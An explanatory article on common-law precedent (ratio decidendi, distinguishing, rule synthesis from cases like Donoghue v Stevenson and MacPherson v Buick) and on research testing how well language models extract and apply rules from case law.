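# Why language models find it hard to turn case law into a rule for a new case

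## How common-law courts decide from earlier cases

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges have made much of the law by deciding disputes. Most common-law countries still leave contract, trusts and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) largely to case law, the body of past decisions, supplemented by some statutes. Anyone who wants to know the law in these areas has to work it out from earlier decisions, each about particular people and events, and then apply it to a dispute that differs from all of them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often recite the rule that lawyers draw from those decisions, but may still misapply the decisions themselves.

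Models can also describe written rules correctly and then misapply them, so part of the difficulty is not specific to case law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which law governs a set of facts, an older statute or the civil code that replaced it. Every model correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the abstract questions about how the changeover works, including models that often made mistakes on cases under the older law, where they had to match the dates in the facts to the right statute. A high rank on general reasoning tests was a poor predictor of success. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of reasoning from large sets of written rules, describes some specific errors. One model identified the relevant fact but misread an exception as meaning its opposite, which reversed the legal result. Another applied several rules one by one but left out the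 rule that combined their effects.

Those rules at least came in fixed words. With case law, the reader has to construct the rule before applying it.

### Precedent, and who has to follow it

Most court cases make no law because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened, so the court just decides whom to believe. A precedent comes from a case in which the parties disagreed about the law itself and the court had to settle the point. Grant Lamond (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, contrasts precedent with personal decisions. Someone who now thinks an earlier decision was wrong has no reason to repeat it just because they made it, but a court may have to follow its earlier decision even if it now thinks that decision was wrong.

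Whether one court must follow another depends on their rank. In England and Wales, as the UK Supreme Court set out in *Willers v Joyce* (2016), decisions of the Supreme Court bind the Court of Appeal, decisions of both bind High Court judges, and decisions of all three bind circuit judges. Otherwise, Lord Neuberger wrote for the court, the law "becomes anarchic". A court's duty to follow decisions from its own level is weaker and more complicated. The Court of Appeal must follow its own past decisions, except where two of them conflict, where one is inconsistent with a decision of the highest court, or where the earlier judges overlooked relevant law. High Court judges should follow one another unless they have a powerful reason not to. A reader therefore needs to know the court and date of each judgment to give it the right weight.

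A judge's duty to follow earlier decisions extends even to those the judge thinks wrong, so it needs a justification. Predictability is a better one than fairness between litigants. Many judges with differing values work on the same body of law, and people can plan their affairs only if they can forecast roughly what any of those judges would do. Lamond argues that fairness fails as a justification because one litigant's mistaken win is no reason to repeat the mistake.

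### What a judgment contains, and which part binds

A typical judgment has five parts. Lamond illustrates them with a dispute over trust property, which one person (the trustee) holds for the benefit of another (the beneficiary).

1. The facts. A trustee wrongly gives the property away. The woman who receives it pays nothing and does not know that the trustee is breaking the trust.
2. The issue, which is the disputed question of law. Must she give the property back?
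3. The reasoning. Both sides are innocent. The trustee had the legal power to transfer the property, and people need to be able to rely on transfers, which favours the woman. But nobody can pass on a greater interest than they have, which favours the beneficiary.
4. The ruling. A person who has received trust property, transferred in breach of trust, and has not paid for it must restore it.
5. The result. The beneficiary wins.

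Later courts must take the ruling into account. The ruling, which lawyers call the ratio decidendi or ratio (Americans usually say "holding"), is the proposition of law for which the case is authority. Other remarks about the law in the judgment are obiter dicta, which may persuade a later court but do not bind it.

Judges rarely label the ratio, and even when they state it, their exact words do not bind anyone. The reader has to extract it from a long, discursive text and choose how broadly to state it. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, distinguishes the rule or principle that explains the result, which binds, from the further reasoning behind that rule, which does not. Burrows, a Justice of that court, concedes that this distinction is somewhat flexible, because it depends on how broadly one states the rule.

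The distinction between a decision and the reasoning behind it can determine what the law is. In *Anns v Merton*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that council building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants whose building had defective foundations. The judges reached this decision using a general two-stage test for when such duties exist. The House of Lords firmly rejected that test in *Caparo v Dickman*, a later case about company auditors, but councils still owed the duty until *Murphy v Brentwood* abolished it some 13 years after *Anns*. Between *Caparo* and *Murphy*, a reader who thought that rejecting the test also overturned the decision would have got the law wrong.

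### Distinguishing: how a later court narrows a ruling

Suppose another trustee gives trust property to someone who also pays nothing, but who has relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. All the conditions of the earlier ruling hold: the recipient has trust property, the trustee transferred it in breach of trust, and nobody paid for it. If the ruling worked like an ordinary rule, it would decide this case too.

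It isn't over, because the later court may distinguish the precedent, that is, decline to follow it on the ground that the facts differ in a way that matters legally. The court can rule that a recipient who meets the three old conditions, but who has also relied on the gift to her disadvantage, may keep the property. Lamond finds only two formal limits on this power:

- the new ruling must keep all the conditions of the earlier ratio, and add to them;
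- the new ruling must still support the result that the earlier court reached.

The reliance ruling stays within both limits. It keeps the three conditions, and the woman in the first case would still lose under it because she had not relied on the gift. A ruling that let recipients keep the property if they acted in good faith could also keep the three conditions, but it would fail the second limit, because the woman had acted in good faith and the court still made her give the property back.

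These limits are loose. A judge who disliked the first decision could satisfy both by noting that the property this time is land and writing "land" into the new ruling. Lamond therefore adds that the new fact must make the case against the earlier outcome stronger than it was on the earlier facts alone. Otherwise the judge is treating the precedent as a mistake, which a court with no power to overrule it may not do. The legal theorist Larry Alexander has argued that judges cannot in general make comparisons of this kind. If he is right, precedent constrains judges much less than lawyers suppose.

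Legal theorists also disagree about whether a precedent lays down a rule, given that later courts can distinguish it. On one view, which Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer have defended in different versions, it does, and later courts have a limited power to amend that rule. This implies that every junior court can amend the highest court's rules, as long as it does so by distinguishing. It also does not match how lawyers talk, because after a court distinguishes a case, they treat the exception as having always been part of the law. Other theorists think later courts are bound by the reasons behind the ruling. That explains why judges write at such length, but courts often distinguish cases on grounds unrelated to the original reasons. Lamond prefers to see a precedent as a decision about which reasons were stronger on one set of facts. Later courts must accept that decision as correct. The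 ratio records the facts that decided the case, and other things being equal, the same facts decide a later case the same way.

Whichever account is best, the ratio is only part of the law. The rest consists of exceptions that no court has yet needed to state.

### Analogy, overruling and the contrast with statutes

When the facts of a new case fall outside the ratio of every precedent, no earlier decision binds the court, but the reasons for an earlier decision may still apply by analogy. Analogies vary in strength. If the law lets people consent to being tattooed, it presumably also lets them consent to decorative branding, which is very similar. Boxing is a more remote analogy for sadomasochism, though both involve deliberate injury. Likeness also depends on the legal issue. In Lamond's example, knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. A court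 may refuse to extend a decision by analogy simply because it finds the reasons for it unpersuasive, but that is never enough to distinguish a precedent that applies.

Overruling an earlier decision removes it as law, normally for past events as well as future ones, whereas distinguishing leaves it standing. Only some courts have the power to overrule, and they use it sparingly. Until 1966 the House of Lords could not depart from its own decisions. Burrows counts 14 cases between then and 2009 in which it expressly used its new power, and three in the UK Supreme Court from 2009 to early 2024, besides several in which the judges overruled a decision without mentioning the power. Burrows thinks judges should mainly ask how clearly wrong the old decision was and how much disruption overruling it would cause.

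One American line of cases includes nearly all of these moves. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss executive officers at will. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it distinguished *Myers*. It classed the work of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, as not executive, so Congress could protect the agency's members from dismissal without cause. From 2010 the Court declined to extend *Humphrey's* to new kinds of agency and criticised its reasoning. But when President Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington still followed *Humphrey's*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the appeals judges considered the case "directly on point".

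On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled the earlier decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority weighed the quality of the old reasoning, its consistency with other decisions, whether the rule was workable, and how far people had relied on it. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the same sort of protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only ones exempt. The justices had the same materials but disagreed about whether the difference between the two cases mattered.

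Applying a statute starts differently, because the legislature has fixed the wording and lawyers have elaborate conventions for interpreting it. A precedent has neither. Lamond warns against making too much of this difference, since the law that a statute creates is not identical to its text either. For example, French law on civil wrongs rests formally on five short articles of a code, with a vast body of decisions interpreting them. Still, one can paste a statute into a question for a language model, but not a ratio, because no authoritative text of the ratio exists.

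### What the machines do

A language model is a program that has learned from examples how to produce text, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A training procedure runs it on an immense quantity of text and adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. Whatever it has learned about the law is spread through those weights. A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes large gains by such systems on complex problems, notably in mathematics and logic, where a checker can verify each step, and notes that their chains can also be irrelevant or repetitive. It is harder to see what could verify the claim that relying on a gift matters and receiving land does not.

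Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the results to the model along with the question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models without any documents or tools, and questions about the holdings of particular recent rulings were among the hardest, with average scores of around 0.1 out of 1. The weights of a model whose training ended before June 2026 also cannot reflect the fact that *Humphrey's Executor* is no longer good law. Retrieval can supply such missing information, but *GPBam* (2026) suggests that it helps less with applying the law. *GPBam* set models essay questions from German public-law examinations and varied how they received the relevant provisions. The share of those provisions that reached the models varied about threefold, while essay scores moved by at most 4.1 points. Supplying about 91 per cent of the provisions directly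 added no more than 3.3 points over ordinary retrieval. These provisions were statutes, but there is no obvious reason to expect retrieval to help more with applying case law.

### From a pile of judgments to a conclusion

Lawyers move back and forth between the steps below. A model, like a student, can do well at one step and badly at another.

1. Read each case and find the facts on which its rule depends.
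2. Combine the cases into one rule that accounts for all their outcomes and that somebody could apply to a new dispute. This is rule synthesis.
3. Work out how much the decided cases settle, and what they leave open.
4. Where a precedent seems to apply, decide whether some difference in the new facts is serious enough to justify a different outcome.
5. Where none applies, look for analogies, which takes knowledge of how things in the world resemble one another and why the resemblance should count.
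6. Where even the analogies are remote, decide on some other ground, or say that the material does not support an answer.
7. Put all of this together and decide the whole case.

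## Reading one case: which facts its rule depends on

The rule of a single case can be hard to identify, even though judges usually explain their decisions at length. Older textbooks imply that a reader can find the sentence in which the judge states the law, check that the decision rests on it, and apply it to later cases much like a statute. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, doubts that finding the rule was ever so simple. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, gives four reasons why this method fails: the judge may state no rule, the stated rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several judges hearing an appeal may state unrelated rules.

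Lücke gives examples. The whole judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) reads "There must be judgment for the defendants", and lawyers have argued ever since about what the case stands for. In *High Trees* (1947) the judge stated a principle about promises so broadly that the Court of Appeal had to narrow it in *Combe v Combe* (1951). Lord Halsbury had already warned in *Quinn v Leatham* (1901) that a judge's general expressions are "governed and qualified by the particular facts" of the case. So even when a judge states a rule, copying it is not enough to establish what the case stands for.

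The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 that the ratio of a case consists of the facts that the judge treated as material, plus the decision on them. Lücke defends a modified form of this theory. In *Hambrook v Stokes*, the defendant's carelessness caused a car accident that endangered a child. The child's mother saw it and died of shock, and her husband recovered damages. If the judge thought it irrelevant that she was the child's mother, the family of an unrelated bystander who died of shock could recover too.

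But the same fact can be described in many ways. In the trust case from the previous section, the woman who had to give the property back had paid nothing for it. Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that she had also not paid a reasonable price. Suppose a later recipient pays half the market value. A rule about people who don't pay a reasonable price would require her to give the property back, but a rule about people who pay nothing would not apply to her.

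### The snail in the ginger beer

Law students usually meet this problem in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a House of Lords case. In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer. The bottle was opaque, and she had drunk most of the ginger beer before the remains of a decomposed snail appeared. She claimed £500 from the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for shock and severe gastroenteritis. She had no contract with Stevenson, so she had to show that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a stranger who drinks its product. The judges held, by three votes to two, that it does.

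They decided this on the assumption that her story was true. Nobody ever proved that there was a snail, because one of the parties died before the trial. This doesn't affect the ratio, which depends on the facts the court took as given.

Everyone agreed that the snail itself was unimportant. A Scottish court had recently rejected a similar claim about a mouse, and Lord Buckmaster, who dissented in *Donoghue*, could see no difference between the cases except that "a mouse is not a snail". The bottle is harder. It was a drink, but as Lamond notes, one could just as truly call it a consumable, a thing made for people to use, or a thing that can hurt someone if its maker is careless. Each description gives a different rule, and the rules give different answers in later cases:

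| If the rule covers | Tainted lemonade in clear glass | Poisoned chocolates | Soap that burns the skin | A defective car | A badly built house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks in opaque bottles | no | no | no | no | no |
| food and drink | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| household goods | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| products that nobody can inspect before they reach the user | only if the taint is invisible | yes | yes | doubtful | unclear |
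| anything negligently made | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" here means only that *Donoghue* does not bind the later court, which might still extend it by analogy.

Lord Atkin, whose speech lawyers quote most, described the rule at several levels of generality. He began with "an article of drink" and moved on to food in a container. He then added soap, ointment and cleaning powder, but only as "articles of common household use". Near the end of his speech to the House of Lords, he referred to a manufacturer of "products". He also said that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by their acts that they ought to have that person in mind. That is the most famous passage in the case, and it would cover far more than manufacturing. Yet a handout from the Insurance Institute of London quotes the view that it "cannot properly be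 regarded as part of the ratio". A program that searched the speech for the rule could accurately quote any of these statements.

The opaque glass survives, in a more abstract form, in Atkin's broadest statement about products, though it looks like a detail that a summary should drop. The duty arises where the manufacturer sells goods in a form meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Dark glass matters because nobody between the factory and the drinker could have checked the contents. So the reader has to generalise from "bottle" to "product" and, separately, from "opaque" to "impossible to inspect".

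In *MacPherson v Buick*, a New York court held the maker of a defective car liable to someone who had not bought it from the maker. Atkin admired the judgment but was not sure that an English court would reach the same result, because the immediate purchaser might have had a chance to examine the car. A reader who had dismissed the opaque glass as an incidental detail would see only a negligently made product and an injured user, and would miss Atkin's doubt.

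Buckmaster thought there was no sensible place to stop. If manufacturers owed this duty for ginger beer, they must owe it for every article, and he could not see why it would not extend to building a house. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked, borrowing the thought from a judge in an older case about a broken carriage. His worry was reasonable, since the House of Lords later went as far as bad foundations in *Anns*, then retreated in *Murphy*.

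The two judges also disagreed about how to read an earlier case, *George v Skivington* (1869). A chemist had sold a man a hairwash, knowing that it was for the man's wife. It injured her, and she won. Buckmaster thought the crucial fact was that the chemist knew who would use the hairwash, because that knowledge would matter only if the court had been treating the case as a kind of fraud. On that reading, it didn't help Mrs Donoghue, who alleged only carelessness, and he wanted courts to stop relying on the case. Atkin read it as a case about an ordinary duty to take care, and as direct authority in her favour. Both were very senior judges working from the same short report. So when a language model seems to get a ratio wrong, it is worth first checking that lawyers agree on the right answer.

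Atkin himself warned against stating the law more widely than a case requires, in case the wider statement leaves out something essential. But a rule can also be too narrow. A rule about snails in opaque bottles of ginger beer would decide almost no other cases, and it would not explain why Mrs Donoghue won. Lamond argues that the judgment as a whole, and especially the court's reasoning, will usually support one level of generality over another. When it doesn't, nobody can state the ruling very precisely.

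### What a reader should take away from a case

How much of the judgment to keep depends on what a precedent is, and the three accounts from the previous section define precedent differently.

If a precedent lays down a rule, the reader needs a list of conditions and a consequence. For *Donoghue*, the conditions would be something like those in Atkin's closing proposition (a manufacturer, a product and no chance of inspection), and the consequence would be a duty. This kind of extraction is the easiest to test, because one can compare a model's statement of the rule with a lawyer's. Its weakness is that later courts can distinguish the case even when every condition holds. Joseph Raz has suggested that later courts may change the rule only as the earlier court would have if it had faced the new facts, and Frederick Schauer has suggested a presumption against distinguishing. Lamond replies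 that courts in practice observe neither limit.

If a precedent instead applies an underlying principle, the reader should extract the justification, and the stated rule is only shorthand for it. In *Donoghue* the justification might be that only the manufacturer could have prevented the harm. This account explains why nobody fixes the exact wording of a ratio. On one version, the justification is whatever best explains the whole body of past decisions, so a reader can't finish reading one case without reading the others. Lamond's main objection is that the account would make too many precedents binding. A later court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. If the justification bound the court, every good analogy would bind it too, and lawyers don't treat analogies as binding.

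Lamond's own account treats a precedent as a weighing of reasons, so the reader has to keep the facts that weighed against the decision as well as those that supported it. A later court cannot distinguish the case by pointing to a fact that was present in it, because the earlier court has already weighed that fact. Mrs Donoghue won even though she had no contract with Stevenson, so a later manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that it had no contract with the person who was hurt. A summary of the facts that supported the decision could easily omit the missing contract, because it did not help make Stevenson liable.

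This account best explains why judges recite so many facts that are left out of the ratio. It also sets a harder test for a language model, which could repeat Atkin's proposition word for word and still accept the missing contract as a reason to distinguish the case, because the proposition does not mention contracts.

### Factors

Researchers who wanted computers to argue from cases had to write down, in advance, which facts counted for which side. They chose disputes about trade secrets, in which one business accuses another of taking its confidential information. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO represented the legally important differences between such cases as "dimensions", scales along which the facts can favour one side more or less. A later program, CATO, simplified these into 26 factors. A factor is a recurring type of fact that favours one side, and CATO's are split evenly, 13 for the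 plaintiff and 13 for the defendant. Four of them are:

- Security-measures: the plaintiff took concrete steps to protect the information. This favours the plaintiff.
- Disclosure-in-negotiations: the plaintiff revealed the information to the defendant while they were negotiating. This favours the defendant.
- Info-reverse-engineerable: someone could work the information out by taking the product apart. This favours the defendant.
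- Info-reverse-engineered: the defendant actually did so. This also favours the defendant.

Listing the factors of a case, with the side that each one favours and the side that won, gives a compact version of what Lamond's account requires. It keeps the losing facts. (CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy, which it uses to judge whether a difference between cases matters.)

Experts solved the level-of-generality problem in advance by choosing the catalogue's categories, so the reader doesn't have to choose them. They decided, for example, that a locked cabinet matters only because it is a security measure. The reader still needs some skill to match the facts to the factors, such as seeing that keeping specifications on a shared drive with no access controls is the same kind of fact as letting every employee watch a secret process. In *Donoghue* there was no agreed list of factors,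 and the judges were in effect arguing about what should go on one.

### Whether models register the factors

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's factors inside three open language models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, all small by current standards. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhang and Ashley tested whether a simple classifier could tell from these numbers alone whether a given factor was present in the passage.

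Zhang and Ashley needed passages with known factors, so they had one language model write thousands of them, each two to four sentences long, in varied industries and styles. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. A human who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with them on 217. Zhang and Ashley then trained the classifiers on about half of the passages and tested them on the rest.

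The classifiers ranked passages containing a factor above passages without it almost perfectly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score for every factor in every model was at least 0.998. Zhang and Ashley also used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a large set of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Much of the information was concentrated in a small number of these features. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average, and five together scored nearly 0.99.

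This result is consistent with models picking out the facts that matter, but a much simpler program did nearly as well. It ignored the models and used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, and it too was close to perfect. A passage about reverse engineering tends to contain words about taking things apart, so a classifier can succeed by detecting vocabulary. As Zhang and Ashley acknowledge, the experiment therefore cannot show whether the models' activations carry any information beyond vocabulary.

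One result from the smallest model suggests where the difference might show. The same feature was the best single indicator both that information could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A lawyer must distinguish these two facts, even though they share most of their vocabulary. The model may still distinguish them using its many other features.

A better test would change the legal facts while keeping the wording almost the same. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures. The word-counting program should fail on these passages, and success using the model's activations would be informative. However, it would show only that the information is present in the model. Testing whether the model uses it would require suppressing the relevant feature and seeing whether the model's answers change. Real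 judgments would be harder to test on because they are long, contain several factors and often record disputes about what happened.

### Facts that nobody mentioned

All of this assumes that the text contains the important facts. It may not when someone describes their own dispute to a chatbot, because the model has only what the user chose to include, and a person who does not know the rule cannot reliably tell which facts it depends on. Someone made ill by a drink with a snail in it will describe the illness and the snail, but may not say whether they could see through the bottle. Users may also leave out facts that hurt their case. Half of CATO's factors favour the defendant, and a plaintiff has little reason to volunteer that they showed the secret to the other side during negotiations.

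Lawyers handle this by asking questions. They need a candidate rule to know what to ask, but the choice of rule depends on the facts, so a good interviewer goes back and forth between the two.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks do not test this work at all. In every benchmark they know of, a legal expert has already organized the relevant facts and removed the rest. Many people have no such expert. Lou and Shin cite an estimate that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. They report a 2011 Federal Judicial Center survey in which chief judges and court clerks complained that such litigants leave out material information or bury it in a long narrative. They also describe an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) in which lay people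 and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated theirs lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions.

There is good evidence that people without lawyers omit facts, but weaker evidence about what models do with those omissions, and Lou and Shin misreport one of their main figures. They write that models silently assume values for omitted facts 41.1 per cent of the time. The number comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where it measures how often models met requirements that the prompt left out. Yang and colleagues listed 60 requirements that a developer might have for a program that explains code, gives travel advice or describes products. They left half of the requirements out of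 each prompt and found that the models still met the missing ones in 41.1 per cent of cases, with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Because the study tested missing instructions about the answer, it is weak evidence about missing facts in a dispute. If any result applies, it is that the models did much worse, at 22.9 per cent, on requirements that matter only in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Noticing that a legal rule depends on an unmentioned fact seems closer to meeting this kind of requirement.

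Lou and Shin are more accurate in reporting that training models to reason step by step makes them 24 per cent worse, on average, at abstaining from questions they cannot properly answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this in *AbstentionBench* when they compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Some of their questions were mathematics and science problems from which they had deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when their chains of thought showed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal signals of whether a problem was solvable, but failed to indicate when it was not. This suggests that part of the problem is that models fail to act on gaps they have already detected,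 which may be easier to fix than a failure to detect them.

Still, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions that were not about case law. The drop is a reason to test current models on legal problems with missing facts, but it is a poor estimate of what such a test would find. When the user knows the missing fact, the model should also ask for it rather than just abstain.

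In their own small experiment, Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on 100 multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy generally fell when they added typing errors to the questions or surrounded them with sentences about beautiful scenery. They draw no firm conclusions because the sample is so small. The questions still contained every fact needed to answer them, so the experiment tests how models handle messy writing but not missing facts. A simple way to test omission would be to take the facts of *Donoghue*, change the names and the product so that the model cannot simply recognise the case, delete any mention of whether the container was opaque, and check whether the model's response requests that fact.

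## Combining several cases into one rule

When a single case supports several rules, as *Donoghue v Stevenson* does, the natural way to choose between them is to look at what courts decided in similar disputes. Finding one rule that fits all of those decisions, or rule synthesis, goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the cases on the point and note which courts decided them.
2. Remove any that are no longer good law.
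3. Line up the facts of each case with its outcome.
4. Propose a rule that gives the right outcome in all of them.
5. Test it on the losing cases, in which someone made the same kind of claim and failed.
6. Restate the rule to fix whatever went wrong, and test it again.

The steps overlap, because choosing the cases and facts already takes some idea of the rule.

### From a jar of poison to a car wheel

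In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the American legal scholar Edward Levi made one line of New York cases famous as an illustration of this process. Rissland and Collins later used the same cases as an example of learning a legal concept. In these cases, a supplier's carelessness harms someone who did not buy from that supplier. At first, courts took the position that this person had no claim, because the supplier owed a duty of care only to the person it had a contract with.

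The line begins with *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), which CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints in shortened form. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. A druggist instead supplied her husband with belladonna, a deadly poison, from a jar that Winchester's business had labelled as dandelion. Winchester had sold the jar to a dealer, who sold it to the druggist, so the Thomases had no contract with Winchester. They still won, because Winchester's negligence had "put human life in imminent danger". By contrast, the court said, a careless wagon builder owes nothing to somebody who hires the wagon from a later owner and is hurt when it overturns.

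Even this one case supports several rules. Judge Gardiner agreed that the Thomases should win, but only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without labelling it as poison. That reasoning would not help someone hurt by a machine. According to the main opinion, Winchester's assistant would have been guilty of manslaughter if Mrs Thomas had died, so a reader could limit the rule to carelessness that would be criminal if it killed someone.

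The line reached Donald MacPherson in 1916. His Buick collapsed and threw him out when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it properly. Judge Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, looked back at what New York's highest court had decided since the poison case:

| Case | What went wrong | Did the stranger win? | Other facts |
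|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v Winchester* (1852) | Belladonna sold as dandelion | yes | The buyer was a dealer, who would not take the medicine himself |
| *Loop v Litchfield* (1870) | A balance wheel on a circular saw broke | no | The maker had pointed out the defect, and the wheel lasted five years |
| *Losee v Clute* (1873) | A steam boiler exploded | no | The buyer had tested the boiler |
| *Devlin v Smith* (1882) | A painters' scaffold collapsed | yes | The builder knew that the painter's workmen would use it |
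| *Torgeson v Schultz* (1908) | A bottle of aerated water exploded | yes | The water was under high pressure |
| *Statler v Ray* (1909) | A large coffee urn exploded | yes | The urn stood in a restaurant |

Buick argued for a narrow rule, under which strangers could sue only over poisons, explosives, weapons and other things whose normal function is to do harm. This rule fits the three oldest cases, and a careful reader in 1880 could have stated it with some confidence. But *Devlin* rules it out, because the court there allowed a stranger to sue over a scaffold, which isn't built to do harm.

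Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who dissented, preferred a rule about things that are dangerous in ordinary use. This rule covers the poison, the pressurised bottle and the urn. The scaffold fits less well, and Bartlett had to argue from the wording of the *Devlin* opinion that the court had regarded a ninety-foot scaffold as inherently dangerous. The boiler is also a problem for the rule, because it's hard to see why a steam-driven coffee urn is dangerous in ordinary use and a steam boiler isn't. MacPherson would lose under Bartlett's rule, since a sound car was not inherently dangerous.

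Cardozo's rule has two conditions. The thing must be reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if made carelessly, and the manufacturer must know that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. All the winning cases satisfy both. The condition about tests also explains why the claim over the boiler failed, since the buyer had tested it. A reader who looked only at winning cases would have had no reason to include that condition. Cardozo still did not fully trust the boiler case and said that it "must be confined to its special facts", which is close to setting it aside.

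Two experienced judges took the same binding decisions and produced two rules that fit them about equally well but gave opposite answers for MacPherson. Choosing between the rules required something besides the outcomes. Cardozo considered the reason for the duty. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, given it three seats, and sold it to a dealer, the one person who almost certainly would not be using it. Cardozo thought it absurd to protect only him. Bartlett relied on what earlier judges had taken for granted, such as the *Thomas* court's assumption that a wagon builder owed strangers nothing. MacPherson had been driving at eight miles an hour, a speed at which a bad car wheel is no more dangerous than a bad carriage wheel.

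Bartlett's point about the wagon is strong. Cardozo could set it aside because the wagon was only an illustration, and therefore obiter, and he remarked that a court might now reject some of the illustrations in *Thomas*.

Cardozo also changed the meaning of "imminently dangerous". The term had described a class of objects, such as poisons. After *MacPherson* it covered anything that would probably be dangerous if made badly, which includes almost any machine. Cardozo wrote that the principle stays the same but "the things subject to the principle do change". That seems to understate the change. Bartlett had treated liability to strangers as a short list of exceptions, and Cardozo's rule extended those exceptions to much of the field. Cardozo also denied that the duty had to come from a contract.

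This makes a model's attempt at synthesis hard to grade. Someone who gave Bartlett's version of the New York rule in 1915 would have made no obvious mistake, but the answer would have been wrong a year later.

Collecting the cases takes legal judgement too. In 1915 a federal appeals court had decided that the maker of a car with a defective wheel was not liable to a person who bought it from a dealer. The facts were almost exactly MacPherson's, but the decision did not bind New York's courts, and Cardozo declined to follow it. He gave some weight to decisions by lower New York courts about an elevator and a defective rope, as signs of the trend, without approving them. Judges can also misstate the facts of earlier cases. Cardozo wrote that a passenger was hurt in *Winterbottom v Wright*, an English case about a mail coach that broke down, but it was the driver, as Bartlett wrote.

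Some cases look relevant to a rule but aren't, because they involve a different kind of legal claim. In *Chysky v Drake Bros* (1923), as CALI recounts, the court that had decided *MacPherson* rejected the claim of a woman hurt by a nail in a cake because she had no contract with the bakery. In 1927 the court relied on *Chysky* to overturn a judgment for a baby hurt by glass in a bottle of milk, and Cardozo agreed. *Chysky* doesn't contradict *MacPherson*, because it was about warranty, a promise of quality that the law reads into a contract of sale, whereas MacPherson had sued for negligence. A program that compared only what happened to the people involved would try to fit both cases under one rule.

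### Checking that the cases still count

A reader who includes an overruled case when combining cases will fit the rule to an outcome that the courts have abandoned. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models can recognise an overruling when given the opinion, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had expressly overruled an earlier decision. The overruling opinions had a median length of about 17,600 words.

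When asked which case or cases an opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71 per cent. Three other models scored 33, 2 and 1 per cent. Models often named only one of several overruled cases, or picked a case that the opinion merely mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest, answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

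Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 was right 75 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 42 per cent, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were right every time when asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely on shallow shortcuts such as comparing dates.

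They may be right, but the experiment can't show that. The correct answer was always yes when the names were in the right order and always no when they were swapped, so a model biased towards answering no would show the same pattern. Qwen3 scored 1 per cent on the first version and 97 per cent on the second, which looks more like such a bias, or a problem with the set-up, than like misreading. A more useful comparison would have been later cases that discuss an earlier one at length without overruling it.

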